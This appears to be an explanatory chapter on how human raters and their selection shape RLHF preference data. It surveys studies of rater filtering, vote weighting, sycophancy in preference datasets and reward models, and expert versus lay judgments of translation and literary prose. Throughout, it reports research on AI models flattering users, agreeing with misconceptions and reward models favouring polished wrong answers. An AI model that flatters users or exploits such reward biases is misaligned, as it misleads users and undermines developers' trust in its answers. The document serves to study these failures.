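Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough overlapping labels, the most common choice among three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If all the comparisons had been equally difficult and the raters had made independent errors, three votes would have raised the figure to about 81%. The smaller gain suggests that extra votes helped less on some comparisons, either because these were close calls or because the raters tended to make the same errors.

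Stiennon and colleagues dismissed the lowest-performing raters during the project, but excluding data from raters with poor agreement rates didn't improve the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less informative than the others, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

NVIDIA filtered much more heavily. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer on a five-point scale, and added two more raters if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. They then kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. They also worked with their vendor, Scale AI, to clarify the guidelines, and the vendor removed ratings from people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers and Scale AI discarded about half of all ratings.

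Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after these improvements. It reached 0.791 after the researchers also removed answers on which the remaining ratings differed by more than 2 points. Clearer instructions may explain part of the increase, but part of it follows directly from removing data on which raters disagreed.

Suppose three lay raters rate the flattering answer to the houseplant seller 4, 4 and 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, while two accountants each rate it 1. Keeping only the three ratings closest to each other removes both accountants' ratings. The answer enters the dataset with an average of 3.67 and apparently strong agreement, and there is no sign in the final ratings that anyone noticed the accountants' ratings were gone.

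HelpSteer3 uses a similar rule for comparisons. Three to five raters compare two answers by choosing one of six options, numbered -3 to 3 without a zero, where each end of the scale means that one answer is "much better". The researchers keep the three closest ratings and discard the item if those differ by more than 2 points. An item with five valid ratings always passes this check, however much the raters disagree, because at least three of them must favour the same answer and ratings favouring the same answer differ by at most 2 points.

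The final ratings have a kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute to recruitment, quality control and filtering. But the filtering alone could produce a similar figure. If five raters chose among the six options at random, the three closest ratings for each item would have a kappa between 0.8 and 0.9. The actual raters clearly weren't guessing, because reward models trained on their choices perform well on separate tests. Still, a kappa calculated after such filtering is weak evidence of how good the raters were.

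### Sending questions to specialists

HelpSteer3 also sent some questions to people with relevant backgrounds. Raters for science and mathematics needed a degree in a relevant subject, those for programming needed work experience in software engineering, and those for languages other than English needed fluency. Raters for ordinary questions had no such requirement. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions produced 40,476 comparisons. About 12% of these were in science and mathematics, 22% in programming and 20% in other languages.

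Choosing raters by degree or work history selects for exposure to a field, but not for willingness to prefer a correct answer that is blunt. Raters could also search the web to check facts, though they weren't allowed to use AI tools, so careful people without expertise may have had some of the same benefit.

Leading laboratories disclose much less about their raters. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, to rate and label data, and took this as a sign that such data remained valuable. The hiring suggests that the companies expected some benefit, though not necessarily less flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected the data.

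Developers also have reason to check what vendors tell them, including claims that raters are doctors or engineers. The same book says that some data companies delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised clients they had never worked with.

### Estimating reliability from the votes

A simple vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that, like the one from Shejole and colleagues, estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people compare 100 pairs of answers. A simplified version works as follows:

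1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Score each rater against the provisional answers. Suppose two raters match them 90% of the time and the other three match them 60% of the time.
3. Turn each score p into a weight, ln(p / (1 - p)). A score of 90% gives a weight of 2.20, and a score of 60% gives 0.41.
4. Vote again using the weights. If the two better raters choose one answer and the other three choose its rival, the totals are 4.39 and 1.22. The two better raters now win, and the estimated probability that they are right is 96%.
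5. Score the raters against the revised answers, and repeat until the results stop changing.

The original method works with probabilities throughout instead of choosing one answer in each round. It estimates separate error rates for each possible correct answer. Both versions assume that raters make mistakes independently. If they do, good raters agree with each other more often than poor ones do, which is how the method identifies them.

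A shared bias breaks this assumption. Suppose two of the five raters are accountants who are right about all 100 pairs. The other three are lay raters who all choose a wrong but flattering answer on the same 30 pairs. Each lay rater also makes five slips on the remaining pairs, never on the same pair as another lay rater. The majority is then wrong on 30 pairs, and the first round of scoring gives these results:

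| Rater | Actually correct | Match with the majority | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each accountant | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Each lay rater | 65% | 95% | 2.94 |

On the 30 disputed pairs, the lay raters have a total weight of 8.83 and the two accountants 1.69. The accountants, who disagreed with the lay raters, are scored as the least reliable, and weighting cuts their share of the influence from 40% in a simple vote to 16%. The flattering answer wins with an estimated probability of 99.9%, and further rounds don't change the result.

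Estimating separate error rates wouldn't solve this. It can represent a rater's bias towards flattery, but it measures that bias against provisional answers that already contain it.

Gold questions can help if they include the kind of case that causes the bias. Suppose the developer verifies the answers to 20 pairs with the same mix of disputed and undisputed cases as the full set. The lay raters would score about 65%, and the accountants would score 100%, which a cautious developer might enter as 95%. On a disputed pair, the accountants would outweigh the lay raters by 5.89 to 1.86. But if all the gold questions came from the 70 undisputed pairs, the lay raters would score about 93%, and the developer would not detect their preference for flattering answers.

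### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also look for raters who contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded differently.

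To find inconsistent raters, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the rater's scores in random groups of the same size

A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly, which the researchers treated as a sign of genuine preferences. They included a theme only if the rater had scored at least five prompts in it.

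The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and simulated small rating projects. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored it as harmful, with 50 as the threshold. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists changes for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The paper's discussion refers to removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", although a median split removes half of all raters.

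The more consistent raters also scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average. Removing the others therefore made the labels stricter and may have reduced noise. The study has no independent measure of harm, so it can't show whether the stricter labels were more accurate.

Filtering raters by their inconsistency ratio could also remove experts for noticing real differences. Two chemistry prompts may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A chemist who rated one 5 and the other 95 would raise their ratio, while someone who rated every chemistry prompt 90 would lower theirs.

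Repeating the same question avoids that problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of a project with 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. But they point out that consistency doesn't guarantee validity. A rater who always interprets "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" would pass the consistency check, as would one who chooses the flattering answer every time. They leave open whether this filtering improves a reward model.

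### Whether selection reduces flattery

None of these studies compared sycophancy with and without its selection procedure. Their tests mostly measured agreement, overall quality or correctness, so they can't show whether the selected raters were less drawn to praise. NVIDIA's datasets provide indirect evidence on a related weakness, the preference for long and neatly formatted answers.

In the first HelpSteer dataset, the correlation between an answer's verbosity and its helpfulness rating was 0.26. In HelpSteer2, which had more raters per answer and stricter checks, it was 0.06. Wang and colleagues conclude that length had less influence on raters. But the answers in HelpSteer2 came from stronger models and were three times as long on average, so the weaker correlation may be due as much to the answers as to the raters.

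Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on the choices of each group of HelpSteer3 raters, so the groups can be compared. They tested the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with one containing a deliberate error. The longer or more formatted answer is correct in the easy version and wrong in the hard version. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Raters whose choices trained the reward model | Easy | Hard |
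|---|---|---|
| General, with no subject requirement | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Science and mathematics, with a relevant degree | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Programming, with work experience | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Languages other than English, with fluency | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The science specialists' choices produced a reward model slightly more resistant to polished wrong answers than the general raters' choices. The programmers' choices produced one that was barely better than chance when the wrong answer looked more polished. The best result on the hard version came from raters selected for their language skills. The groups rated different prompts and contributed different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, but it does show that hiring people with professional experience isn't enough to produce a reward model that resists polished wrong answers.

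On the benchmark's programming questions, the reward model trained on the programmers' choices scored 65.5%, while the one trained on the science specialists' choices scored 68.5%. The programmers' instructions are a likely explanation. NVIDIA had told them to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. Those standards are reasonable for software that other people will maintain, but the benchmark's programming questions test only correctness.

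## What existing preference datasets reward

The HelpSteer results concern polish. To find out whether raters reward agreement with the user, researchers have reanalyzed other datasets of human choices, usually by having an AI label the answers and then checking which kind people had preferred. These choices come mainly from users and crowdworkers rather than domain experts, so they show what experts would have to improve on.

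### Agreement as a predictor of preference

Much of the evidence that human ratings teach sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the company's HH-RLHF dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and concision. One feature was how well an answer matched the beliefs, biases and preferences that the user had stated or implied. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred if the two answers were otherwise equal.

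The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. If agreement had an effect that large, the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers would win 56% of the time. Under the optimisation pressure from the earlier worked example, a policy that started by giving both answers equally often would end up giving the agreeable one 77% of the time.

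GPT-4's label for agreement didn't depend on whether the user was right. The regression partly corrects for this by comparing equally truthful answers, but two answers to the houseplant seller could be equally truthful even if only one mentioned the $3 loss. Some of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for agreeing with users who are right.

### Correct answers against persuasive wrong ones

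In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They then compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers told a model to write subtly deceptive paragraphs, generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore tests raters against something close to a worst case rather than the flattery a typical chatbot produces.

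Claude 2's reward model scored paragraphs that agreed with a misconception above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. A bare correction is also unhelpful, so its brevity may explain this result as much as a preference for agreement does. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing paragraphs, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

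Five crowdworkers then judged each pair of a persuasive paragraph and an explained correction, giving 1,330 comparisons. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. They hadn't written the prompts, so they had no personal stake in the belief, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. Their mistakes therefore seem to come more from missing knowledge than from a wish for pleasing answers. Expertise should reduce such mistakes, though a few minutes with a search engine might too. The paper argues for methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings", but it didn't test experts or raters with access to sources.

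The researchers call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that some of the misconceptions may be true. The hardest group includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, which a well-informed rater might reasonably defend.

They also measured how much a better judge could have reduced sycophancy. They instructed a model to deceive, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which always picked a truthful answer if there was one, would have reduced that to about 25%. Better ratings could have prevented many of the sycophantic picks, but not the remaining quarter, because in those cases the model hadn't written a truthful answer.

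Results on more ordinary prompts were mixed. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to be wrong because of a user's suggestion or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to whether the user liked a piece of writing. The same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for honesty. A developer might therefore reduce sycophancy somewhat by changing the instructions without changing the raters.

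Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training probably contribute to sycophancy too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at each released training stage of three model families. Sycophancy is hard to measure at the earliest stages because only 15-48% of answers from models with only pretraining were coherent and addressed the user's situation, compared with over 90% for most later versions.

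### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

*ELEPHANT* (2025) looked for social sycophancy, meaning excessive validation of how users want to see themselves, in preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. About two-thirds of the requests came from the PRISM dataset and the rest from UltraFeedback and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to suggest indirect action.

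In the houseplant example, that pattern would favour an answer that opened warmly and softened the bad news, but not necessarily one that hid the loss. Emotional validation is sometimes appropriate, and the comparison doesn't separate those cases from the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a later version of the same research that covers four datasets and again finds only small differences.

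Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work or worked at Meta, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 18,060 examples from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment, or 41,783 in total. Community Alignment asks people in five countries to choose among four answers, so the researchers split each choice into pairs of answers.

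An AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, sorted each claim into one of seven categories. A claim could be valid (the Earth orbits the Sun), partially valid (cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet), invalid (the Great Wall of China is visible from space), unsupported (turmeric cures arthritis) or contested (remote work is more productive). It could also rest on religion or values, or be unverifiable, such as a user's report that their boss yelled at them. If a user made several claims, the breakdown by validity used the worst label.

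The grader then scored each answer's agreeability from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The agreeability gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer scored higher than the other answer, minus the percentage in which it scored lower. The grader separately flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
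|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Users of the site | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Agreeability gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |
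| Gap in flagged agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

These results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like being agreed with. The overall gaps are modest, and in all three datasets raters rightly preferred agreement when the user was factually correct. They also marked down needless disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, an answer that wrongly challenged the user lost about 74% of the time when the other answer did not.

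The last row of the table understates the problem. In 80-87% of comparisons, both answers had the same flag, so the rater could not choose between warranted and unwarranted agreement. When only one answer was flagged, it won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The corresponding figures for agreeability in general are 59%, 59% and 52%, so raters in HH-RLHF favoured unwarranted agreement almost as much as agreement of any kind. Their 58% preference is close to the 60% preference that grew to 98% in the first example of policy training. However, the flagged answers may also have had other merits, so the 58% isn't a pure measure of the appeal of agreement.

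The datasets differ most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For example, a user whose landlord ignored black mould might claim that it is fair to lower the landlord's ratings using several fake accounts. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer to such claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only categories with more than 100 comparisons and give no margins of error for them. With about 100 comparisons, the margin would be roughly 13 points either way, so the Chatbot Arena result would probably still differ from zero, but the Community Alignment result might not.

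The preference for agreement also varied with the user's attitude and the stakes. When users with an invalid claim seemed open to criticism, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Across all claims, the preference for agreement was stronger when users signalled they wanted validation. As the stakes rose from low to high, that preference grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A developer couldn't correct for all of this variation by subtracting one fixed penalty for agreement.

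### Why the datasets don't compare experts with lay raters

None of the three datasets selected its raters for knowledge of the subject, and the raters judged different material, so the table isn't a ranking of raters from careful annotators to self-interested users. In Community Alignment, 37% of examples involved the user's view of themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena had a larger share of invalid claims than HH-RLHF, and more users who didn't want to be contradicted.

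The datasets also differed in the answers they compared. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models. In Community Alignment, 70% of the pairs tied on agreeability, so its raters had fewer chances to show whether they preferred the more agreeable answer.

On invalid moral claims, the gap was largest among people voting on their own conversations, smaller among crowdworkers playing the user, and absent among Community Alignment's annotators. This order fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that ratings become more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts. Several other factors could also explain it, including differences in prompts and instructions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to all three kinds of rater and to experts.

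Community Alignment's raters weren't uniformly resistant either. Among those in the United States, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, though this figure is imprecise because its 375 comparisons come from only about 125 choices. The dataset's overall gap was also low in the English part, at +0.7, so language doesn't explain the low gap.

All of these figures depend on the AI grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked it on 299 answers that three of them had labelled by hand, and it matched the majority label 92% of the time. In every mismatch, the grader flagged unwarranted agreement and most of the researchers didn't. They also compared it with two other AI graders on the preference data. The graders agreed moderately on which answers to flag (kappas of 0.39 to 0.52) and less on which of two answers was more agreeable (0.29 to 0.41). All three found positive overall gaps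 in every dataset. If many of their errors are random, the true gaps are probably larger than the measured ones, because random mislabelling pulls a gap towards zero.

Meta trains chat models on signals like these, so it has a stake in the answer. Three of the study's authors also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. The study places more of the blame on automated grading criteria and the use of personal profiles, but developers control those too. The team has released its code, so outsiders can check the analysis more easily. But it didn't train a model on the raters' choices, so the gaps don't show what a model would learn from them.

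### Answers altered to be more agreeable

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell what a rater was responding to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They then used GPT-4o to prepare the answers in three steps:

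1. Write an ordinary answer to the question.
2. Rewrite it to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, without going over the top.
3. Rewrite that version again to take the agreeable language out.

They compared the second version with the third. Both had been rewritten, so any quirks that rewriting introduced were more likely to appear in both. They made similar pairs for length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness.

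For every feature except vagueness, three people recruited through the website Prolific judged each pair. A majority of the three chose the agreeable version about half the time. Three AI graders, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75-85% of the time. A developer who had replaced lay raters with these graders would have got a signal that favoured agreement more.

The human figure of 50% could mean that raters were indifferent to sycophancy, or that half of them liked it and half disliked it. How often the raters agreed with each other suggests that they had no shared preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored each pair of answers 1 if all three raters agreed and two-thirds if they split two to one, leaving out ties and three-way splits. The average for sycophancy was 74.1%, while three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 75%.

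Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork. On average, the models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. The researchers treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but if the majority vote on a pair is close to a coin toss, even an excellent reward model would disagree with it about half the time.

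The evidence that reward models exaggerate human tastes is stronger for length, jargon and vagueness. The models chose the longer version of an answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it was labeled the better answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, it was labeled better 65.5% of the time, but the reward models chose the formatted version about as often as people did.

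To correct the reward models, the researchers then trained them on extra pairs in which the losing answer had been made worse in one of these ways. This brought the models closer to human choices on vagueness and jargon. On sycophancy, their disagreement with the human majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change well within the margin of error.

Only the vagueness pairs were judged by people with specialist knowledge. Many of the questions were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers rated the answers themselves. Their agreement score was 85.7%, the highest for any feature, and the original reward models disagreed with their majority choice on more than half of the pairs. This suggests that specialists can clearly agree in disliking answers that sound comprehensive but contain little, and that a reward model trained on general preference data can fail to reflect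 that preference. However, the raters had designed the study, so they knew what it was testing. No lay raters judged the same pairs, so we can't tell whether specialist knowledge was necessary to recognize how little the vague answers contained.

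## Expert and lay judges on the same writing

The effect of expertise is easier to isolate when expert and lay judges read the same texts. Writing suits this comparison because chat models easily produce smooth prose, which a reader may mistake for good writing. The evidence comes mainly from translation, where judges can check a text against its source, and from literary imitation, where they rely more on taste.

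### Professional translators and crowd workers

In 2018, researchers claimed that a machine had translated Chinese news as well as professional translators, because bilingual crowd workers' ratings of the machine and human translations did not differ significantly. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objected that the evidence supporting the use of crowd workers came from older systems, and suggested that expert translators would make finer distinctions.

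In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared expert and lay raters using news translations from WMT 2020, a machine translation competition. They chose ten versions for each of two language pairs, including human translations. Six professional translators marked up to five errors in each segment of text. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 point for most minor errors, and 25 points for a garbled segment. Six other professionals gave each segment an overall rating from 0 to 6, and crowd workers used the same scale.

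The table shows four of the ten Chinese-to-English versions, with their ranks in brackets. VolcTrans and THUNLP are machine systems.

| Version | Rank in the competition, from crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0-6 | Professionals, 0-6 | Professionals' error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | Not rated | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human translation B | 9 of 9 | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
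| VolcTrans | 1 of 9 | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 8 of 9 | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |

The competition's crowd workers ranked human translation B last, while the professionals ranked it above every machine system. The competition's workers compared each translation with an English reference translation rather than the Chinese source, which may explain part of the difference. But crowd workers who used the same scale as the professionals still ranked five machine systems above translation B. The professionals found fewer accuracy errors and fewer fluency errors in the human translations, so the crowd workers weren't simply preferring smoother English to accuracy.

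On translations from English into German, crowd workers using the 0-6 scale agreed with the professionals on the best two versions, both human. The competition's own German raters, who were researchers and translators, ranked a third human translation last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third. Raters with some relevant background can therefore still rank translations differently from professionals, though the competition also collected far fewer ratings, which may partly explain the difference.

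The two groups of professionals ranked the versions almost identically, so their verdict doesn't depend on a few people's quirks. But professionals could share conventions that ordinary readers don't care about. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) recruited 15 avid readers, who said they read between 12 and 120 books a year, to compare published translations of novels and other books with AI versions. The readers read excerpts of about 8,000 words, took a day's break, and then compared the versions passage by passage. They preferred the human translations. The sample is small, but it suggests that keen readers given long excerpts can share the professionals' preference for human work.

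### Trained writers and general readers

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared expert and lay judgments of literary prose. They recruited 28 writers, almost all of them students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing. Three writers imitated each of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Virginia Woolf and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each author, they received 20 excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a passage to recreate in 200 to 450 words. They earned $75 a text and had no time limit.

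Three chat models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that version would have to recreate.

The 28 writers then served as the expert judges but never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific. Each judge saw a human text and an AI text with the same content, without being told which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, judges also saw the original author's passage and chose the text closer to its style. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair, and the majority decided the result.

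| Comparison | Experts chose the human text | Lay judges chose the human text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 |
| Style, prompted AI (150 pairs) | 72.0% | 52.7% | 19.3 |
| Style, fine-tuned AI (90 pairs) | 18.9% | 20.0% | -1.1 |

When the AI was only prompted, the experts strongly preferred the human text. After the AI was fine-tuned, they chose its text as better written in 62.2% of pairs. The change of model doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o won only 12% of its comparisons among experts when prompted and about five times that share after fine-tuning.

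Lay judges chose the human text over prompted AI in 44% of 150 pairs. This is compatible with no preference, because coin tosses would usually give the human text between 42% and 58% of the wins. The 6.7-point gap after fine-tuning is also uncertain, because with 90 pairs the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

In a companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used the same design with many more lay judges. They compared 28 MFA-trained readers with 516 general readers and analysed individual choices instead of majority votes, which tend to exaggerate a group's leaning. Their odds ratios imply that the trained readers chose the prompted AI text for quality about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, with figures of 58% and 70%. The gap shrank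 from about 31 points to 12 but remained statistically significant.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the trained readers' choices imply a score for human text about 1.0 higher than for prompted AI text, but 0.3 lower than for fine-tuned AI text. A reward model that learned their taste perfectly would heavily penalise the usual chatbot style and reward a policy for adopting the fine-tuned style. That might improve the prose, but it wouldn't reproduce the experts' original preference for human writing.

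### The reasons judges gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked every judge to explain each choice in two to five sentences and quote from the texts. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow. They described emotional effects in general terms such as "moving" or "powerful". One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences.

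Experts wrote more than lay judges, an average of 126 words compared with 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed imagery, syntax, and the narrator's voice and inner life, and marked down repetition and overwriting. Two experts who judged the same pair of Annie Ernaux imitations both objected that one version explained too much, but they quoted different lines as evidence.

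These differences sometimes led to opposite choices. One pair of passages described a character called Kant, who is steeped in internet culture. An expert preferred the version with more slang because it let the character's voice through. A lay judge had to reread that version and preferred the simpler one. In other cases, experts and lay judges agreed for different reasons. An expert and a lay judge both preferred a fine-tuned imitation of Marilynne Robinson, the expert for the rhythm of its repeated clauses and the lay judge because it was "very poetic".

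The question encouraged judges to think about smoothness. In the companion study's screenshots, the criteria listed are coherence (how well ideas flow together), fluency ("natural and smooth writing"), and effectiveness. A lay judge who rewarded flow was following the instructions. The experts also applied other criteria, which suggests that training gave them a broader idea of quality. Lay judges might have noticed more if the question had mentioned voice or clichés, but neither study tested this.

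The reasons experts write down may also differ from what caused their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had preferred AI text. One writer said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one. Experts may therefore know what distinguishes original prose from polished prose and still choose the polished version.

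### Better writing or missing cues

The experts may have changed their preference because fine-tuning made the writing better, or because it removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language they had used to recognise AI text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest the second explanation as a possibility. The two explanations overlap, because a cliché is both a sign of AI authorship and a fault in the writing.

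There is some evidence that signs of machine writing affected readers' choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the texts through Pangram, an AI detector, which flagged 97% of the prompted AI texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, trained readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like, while general readers were much less sensitive to the difference. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices, but practically none of it after fine-tuning.

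Together, the three stylistic features the researchers measured accounted for about 25% of the link in the prompted texts. Most of what put the trained readers off therefore remains unidentified. The analysis is also correlational, so it can't show that removing clichés would by itself have changed anyone's judgment.

Experts came to prefer the AI, and the results suggest that the fine-tuned texts had something they valued beyond the absence of AI cues. If the experts had only lost the ability to recognise the AI and found the texts equally good, they should have split about evenly and agreed less with one another. Instead, their agreement on quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. With the original in front of them, they also judged the fine-tuned text closer to the original author's style in 81% of pairs. However, the reversal depends on only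 30 fine-tuned texts, one per author.

Once clichés no longer put the experts off, they may have favored polished prose much as the lay judges did. The researchers had used GPT-4o to correct errors, awkward constructions and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned texts, but they describe no similar clean-up of the human texts. The human writers may also have been at a disadvantage because, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge, people who write well aren't necessarily good at imitating others.

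Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature at a time. They could remove only the clichés from the prompted AI texts, or add clichés to the human ones, and see whether the experts' choices changed. Giving every text the same clean-up, or none, would test the effect of polish. Researchers could also ask judges to guess the source of each text after choosing. If experts marked AI text down only when they recognised it, their verdict would depend partly on who they thought had written it.

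Researchers could test whether the fine-tuned texts were actually better by submitting longer pieces to magazine editors, or by checking whether readers chose to continue a story and what they remembered of it a month later. Comparing the AI text with the original author's passage would also help, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided this because judges might have recognised the passage or found it online.

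The experts had competed against the AI, and many hoped to earn a living by writing, which makes their judgments harder to interpret. One said in an interview that "you want to always be picking the person". An expert who suspected that a text came from a machine therefore had a reason to reject it, whatever its quality. This bias could have inflated the 82.7% preference for human writing. It can't explain the later preference for text from fine-tuned AI, which the experts may have chosen because they thought a person wrote it.

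The writers had also done the same kind of assignment, so they knew its difficulties in a way the lay judges didn't. A separate panel of editors or trained writers who hadn't competed would remove both problems, but not the influence of a common education. In the interviews, one writer compared AI's uniform voice with the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs", and another said that many students arrive having read the same books. The experts' agreement may partly reflect what their programmes taught them to admire.

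Experts in other fields can also favour polished text. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took passages from research papers on language processing and had GPT-3.5 improve them, using instructions such as "Please polish the following text". In a pilot study, 20 experts in the field rated the rewritten passages as more understandable and more exciting overall, even though they expressed negative attitudes towards language models. The rewriting may well have made the passages clearer, but both versions described the same research, so the extra excitement probably came from the wording.

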